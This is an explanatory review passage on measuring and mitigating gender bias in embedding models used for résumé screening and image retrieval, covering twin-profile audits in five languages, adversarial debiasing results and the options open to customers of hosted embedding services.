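Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, tested 11 open embedding models on invented freelancer profiles in five languages. They made a second version of each of 669 profiles, changing only the wording that marks gender, such as pronouns and the endings of job titles. They then ranked both versions for 200 project descriptions, keeping all competing profiles the same.

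The table shows how often both twins reached the top 10, as a share of the cases in which at least one did:

| Both twins in the top 10 (%) | English | Dutch | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | 100 | 100 | 20 | 41 | 25 |
| Arctic Embed (v2, large) | 100 | 100 | 74 | 53 | 73 |
| Qwen3 Embedding (0.6B) | 100 | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 |

In French, switching a profile's gender moved it an average of 525 places in E5's ranking, though mostly far below the part of the list a recruiter would see. The masculine version almost always ranked higher. With Arctic Embed, the average move was 114 places, and neither version consistently ranked higher. Arctic Embed was also the most accurate of the 11 models, so accuracy and fairness didn't conflict here.

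The perfect scores in English don't contradict Wilson and Caliskan, because the English twins differed only in a few pronouns and the audit didn't vary names. Even in French, a high score can be misleading. Jouanneau and colleagues warn that models trained mainly on English may look stable because they hardly detect the grammatical endings.

### Does bias in embeddings predict biased outcomes?

Auditing every possible use of a model is expensive. If a general test of the model's embeddings could predict biased outcomes, developers could find problems earlier. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) found that such predictions can be very accurate for zero-shot search with two CLIP models and BLIP-2.

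One of their experiments used 1,000 face pictures for each of six groups, such as Black women. For each picture, the researchers computed the kind of association score described earlier, comparing the picture's similarity to 25 very positive words with its similarity to 25 very negative ones. They also retrieved the 500 words nearest to the picture from a list of about 20,000 and averaged people's ratings of how positive those words were. They then correlated the two numbers across the pictures in each group.

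The correlation averaged 0.83 across 114 such analyses. Forty-two of these were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant scenes retrieve pleasant words, but the averages for the four other types of experiment were similar, from 0.78 to 0.91.

The correlation is partly built in, because the association scores and the retrieval results come from the same similarities. A picture close to "happy" and far from "abusive" gets a high association score, and "happy" is likely to be among the words retrieved for it. Pictures of ordinary objects and scenes showed equally high correlations in the baseline checks. The researchers computed the correlations across pictures within each group, which doesn't test whether the groups with the worst average scores got the worst results.

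However, the correlations were only 0.51 and 0.53 when BLIP-2 retrieved pictures for phrases about Asian men and Black men. The high average still supports the conclusion that a test using the same kinds of text and images as the application should be informative, because a zero-shot system bases its outcomes directly on the similarities.

### Weaker links after fine-tuning

Studies of models fine-tuned for a task found a weaker link. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) altered the bias in the language model RoBERTa, then fine-tuned it to recognise 28 occupations from online biographies. When they left the bias unaltered, the model's association of each occupation with "she" or "he" correlated moderately (0.43) with the gap, after fine-tuning, in how well it recognised women and men in that occupation.

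But projecting gender directions out of the embeddings before fine-tuning hardly changed the gender gaps in the model's predictions. The fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise surgeons whose biographies had used "he" as those whose biographies had used "she". Even a version with no pretraining developed a very similar pattern of gaps.

The biographies used for fine-tuning explained most of the pattern, since occupations with few women in them had the largest gaps against women. But balancing the numbers of women and men in each occupation didn't help. Steed and colleagues suggest that these counts are only a proxy for how the biographies describe people.

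Other evidence is mixed on whether a model's associations predict bias in its decisions. Ghate and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues (2022), who found weak correlations in language models, and Cabello and colleagues (2023), who found inconsistent ones in fine-tuned vision-language models. In the second study, however, gender-neutral pretraining reduced differences between groups. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes a 2021 comparison of hundreds of models that found no reliable correlation. But *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that when bias was reduced while training a model on one task, the benefit could survive fine-tuning on another.

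Differences in measurement explain part of the disagreement. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) notes that earlier studies used one measure for the model's internal bias and an unrelated one for its outputs. Using the same measure for both, it found that bias did carry over when users gave a model instructions without fine-tuning it. A shared measure makes the comparison more direct, but it also makes agreement more likely, as in the image searches.

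Some embedding measures are also unstable. Yadav compared the biographies of women and men in the same profession and treated lower similarity as a sign of bias. One kind of fine-tuning lowered the average similarity from 0.776 to 0.599, but this difference became unstable and sometimes reversed after Yadav subtracted the average vector from every embedding or removed a few dominant directions. Subtracting the same vector from every résumé shifts all the scores for a given job by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same unless the program then rescales the vectors. Because the measure can change this much without changing the ranking, it can't reliably predict who gets selected.

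### What a fitted scorer can remove or add

Suppose that one coordinate of an embedding stands for qualifications and another for gender. Two equally qualified applicants, a man and a woman, lie at (0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, −0.2). The following scorers all use these same embeddings:

| Scorer | Weights | Man | Woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the job description | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
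| Fitted to fair ratings | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Fitted to ratings that penalise women | (1, 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Fitting can therefore remove the effect of a gender difference in the embeddings or make it five times as large. The third case is a serious risk with real data, because the most readily available ratings are past hiring decisions, which may be biased.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested ways to limit this risk. They used 24,000 synthetic applicants, each with a short biography, structured information such as education and experience, and two suitability scores, one unbiased and one biased by gender. They trained scorers only on the biased scores, as most employers would have to, and kept the unbiased ones for evaluation.

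Nine embedding models, including two that OpenAI offers through its online service, turned the biographies into vectors. The researchers computed and stored these vectors before training, so the embedding models stayed frozen and training changed only the small neural network that combined the vectors with the structured information.

### Training against an adversary

To discourage the network from using gender, the researchers added a second output that tries to predict it. The first layers turn an applicant's data into a shared representation z. One output uses z to predict the suitability score, and the other, the adversary, uses z to predict gender. Training minimises:

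total loss = score loss + λ × gender loss

On its own, this would encourage z to contain more information about gender. The researchers therefore placed a gradient reversal layer between z and the adversary. It has no effect when the network makes a prediction. During training, it flips the sign of the correction that the adversary sends back to the shared layers:

1. The adversary's weights change so that it predicts gender better.
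2. The shared layers change so that the score prediction improves and the adversary's prediction gets worse.

The number λ sets the strength of the second pressure. If training succeeds, z keeps what helps predict suitability and loses much of what reveals gender. But biased scores depend partly on gender, so the score loss rewards keeping gender information in z while the adversary penalizes it.

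The researchers trained scorers with and without the adversary, on the original biographies and on versions without names, pronouns and titles. The table gives medians over the nine embedding models, calculated from the researchers' results. "Qualified applicants" are the top 100 by unbiased score, and the second column shows the average of the rates for men and women.

| Biographies and training | Gender split in the top 100 | Qualified applicants found (%) | Gap between men and women (points) |
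|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no adversary | 78 to 22 | 65.5 | 52.7 |
| Original, adversary | 64 to 36 | 77.3 | 30.8 |
| Scrubbed, no adversary | 58 to 42 | 73.2 | 15.0 |
| Scrubbed, adversary | 57 to 43 | 79.2 | 17.2 |

On the original biographies, the adversary made the selection both fairer and more accurate. Both can improve when the training scores are biased, because a scorer that doesn't reproduce the bias selects more of the qualified women. Removing the explicit gender terms narrowed the gap much more than the adversary did, probably because it weakened the gender signal before training began.

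Adding the adversary to scrubbed biographies raised the number of qualified applicants found but didn't consistently improve fairness. The difference between 15.0 and 17.2 points means little, because the reported rates imply about 50 qualified applicants of each gender, so finding one more or one fewer changes a rate by 2 points.

### Why deleting gender terms wasn't enough

A classifier could identify an applicant's gender from the original data with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the embedding model. After scrubbing, its accuracy was still 74.5% to 80.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure came from OpenAI's larger model.

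Word choice can reveal an applicant's gender. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's résumés more often used words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often used "repaired" and "competed". A scorer can reduce its error on biased ratings by relying on such words, even if it never receives a name or pronoun. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that had learned to penalise graduates of women's colleges.

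Recoverable gender information doesn't have to affect the score. Here some of it probably did, since the median selection from scrubbed biographies was split 58 to 42 by gender, although the qualified applicants were almost evenly divided.

In their Brookings Institution article *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue that removing every cue to gender or race is infeasible and sometimes unwise, because these cues are often part of relevant achievements. A scholarship for women engineers, for example, reveals gender but is also evidence of ability. Deleting names would have eliminated the differences between groups in their experiment, where only the names varied, but real résumés differ in many other ways.

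### When another company hosts the model

Many organisations get embeddings by sending text to a provider's server instead of running a model themselves. They can't rebalance the training data or change the encoder's weights. They also can't count how often names and occupations occur together in the training data, so if their rankings are biased, they may never learn why.

The vectors still leave considerable room for correction. A customer can:

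- edit the text before sending it, by removing names or rewording the job description;
- project an attribute direction out of the returned vectors, or equalise the groups' means;
- fit a scorer to the vectors, with or without an adversary, as Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys did with OpenAI's models;
- change the cutoff for selection, within the legal limits on group-specific cutoffs;
- switch to another model and embed everything again.

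Apart from text edits and switching models, most of these corrections need examples labelled with gender, race or the correct decision, which the provider doesn't supply. They are also specific to one model. An attribute direction estimated in one embedding space has no meaning in another, so the customer has to repeat the work when the provider replaces the model.

An employer who buys a finished screening product may get only a ranked list. The employer can then edit the résumés or rerank the results, but can't transform the embeddings or fit a scorer to them. Outside researchers usually have even less access, so Wilson and Caliskan tested open models as stand-ins for commercial systems.

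Testing for bias requires less access than correcting it. Anyone who can submit two versions of a résumé and see how they rank can run the twin test used by Jouanneau and colleagues. The test measures the outcome directly, so it doesn't depend on the disputed link between embedding bias and decisions. But it detects only the effects of differences the tester thought to vary, as the English twins without names show.
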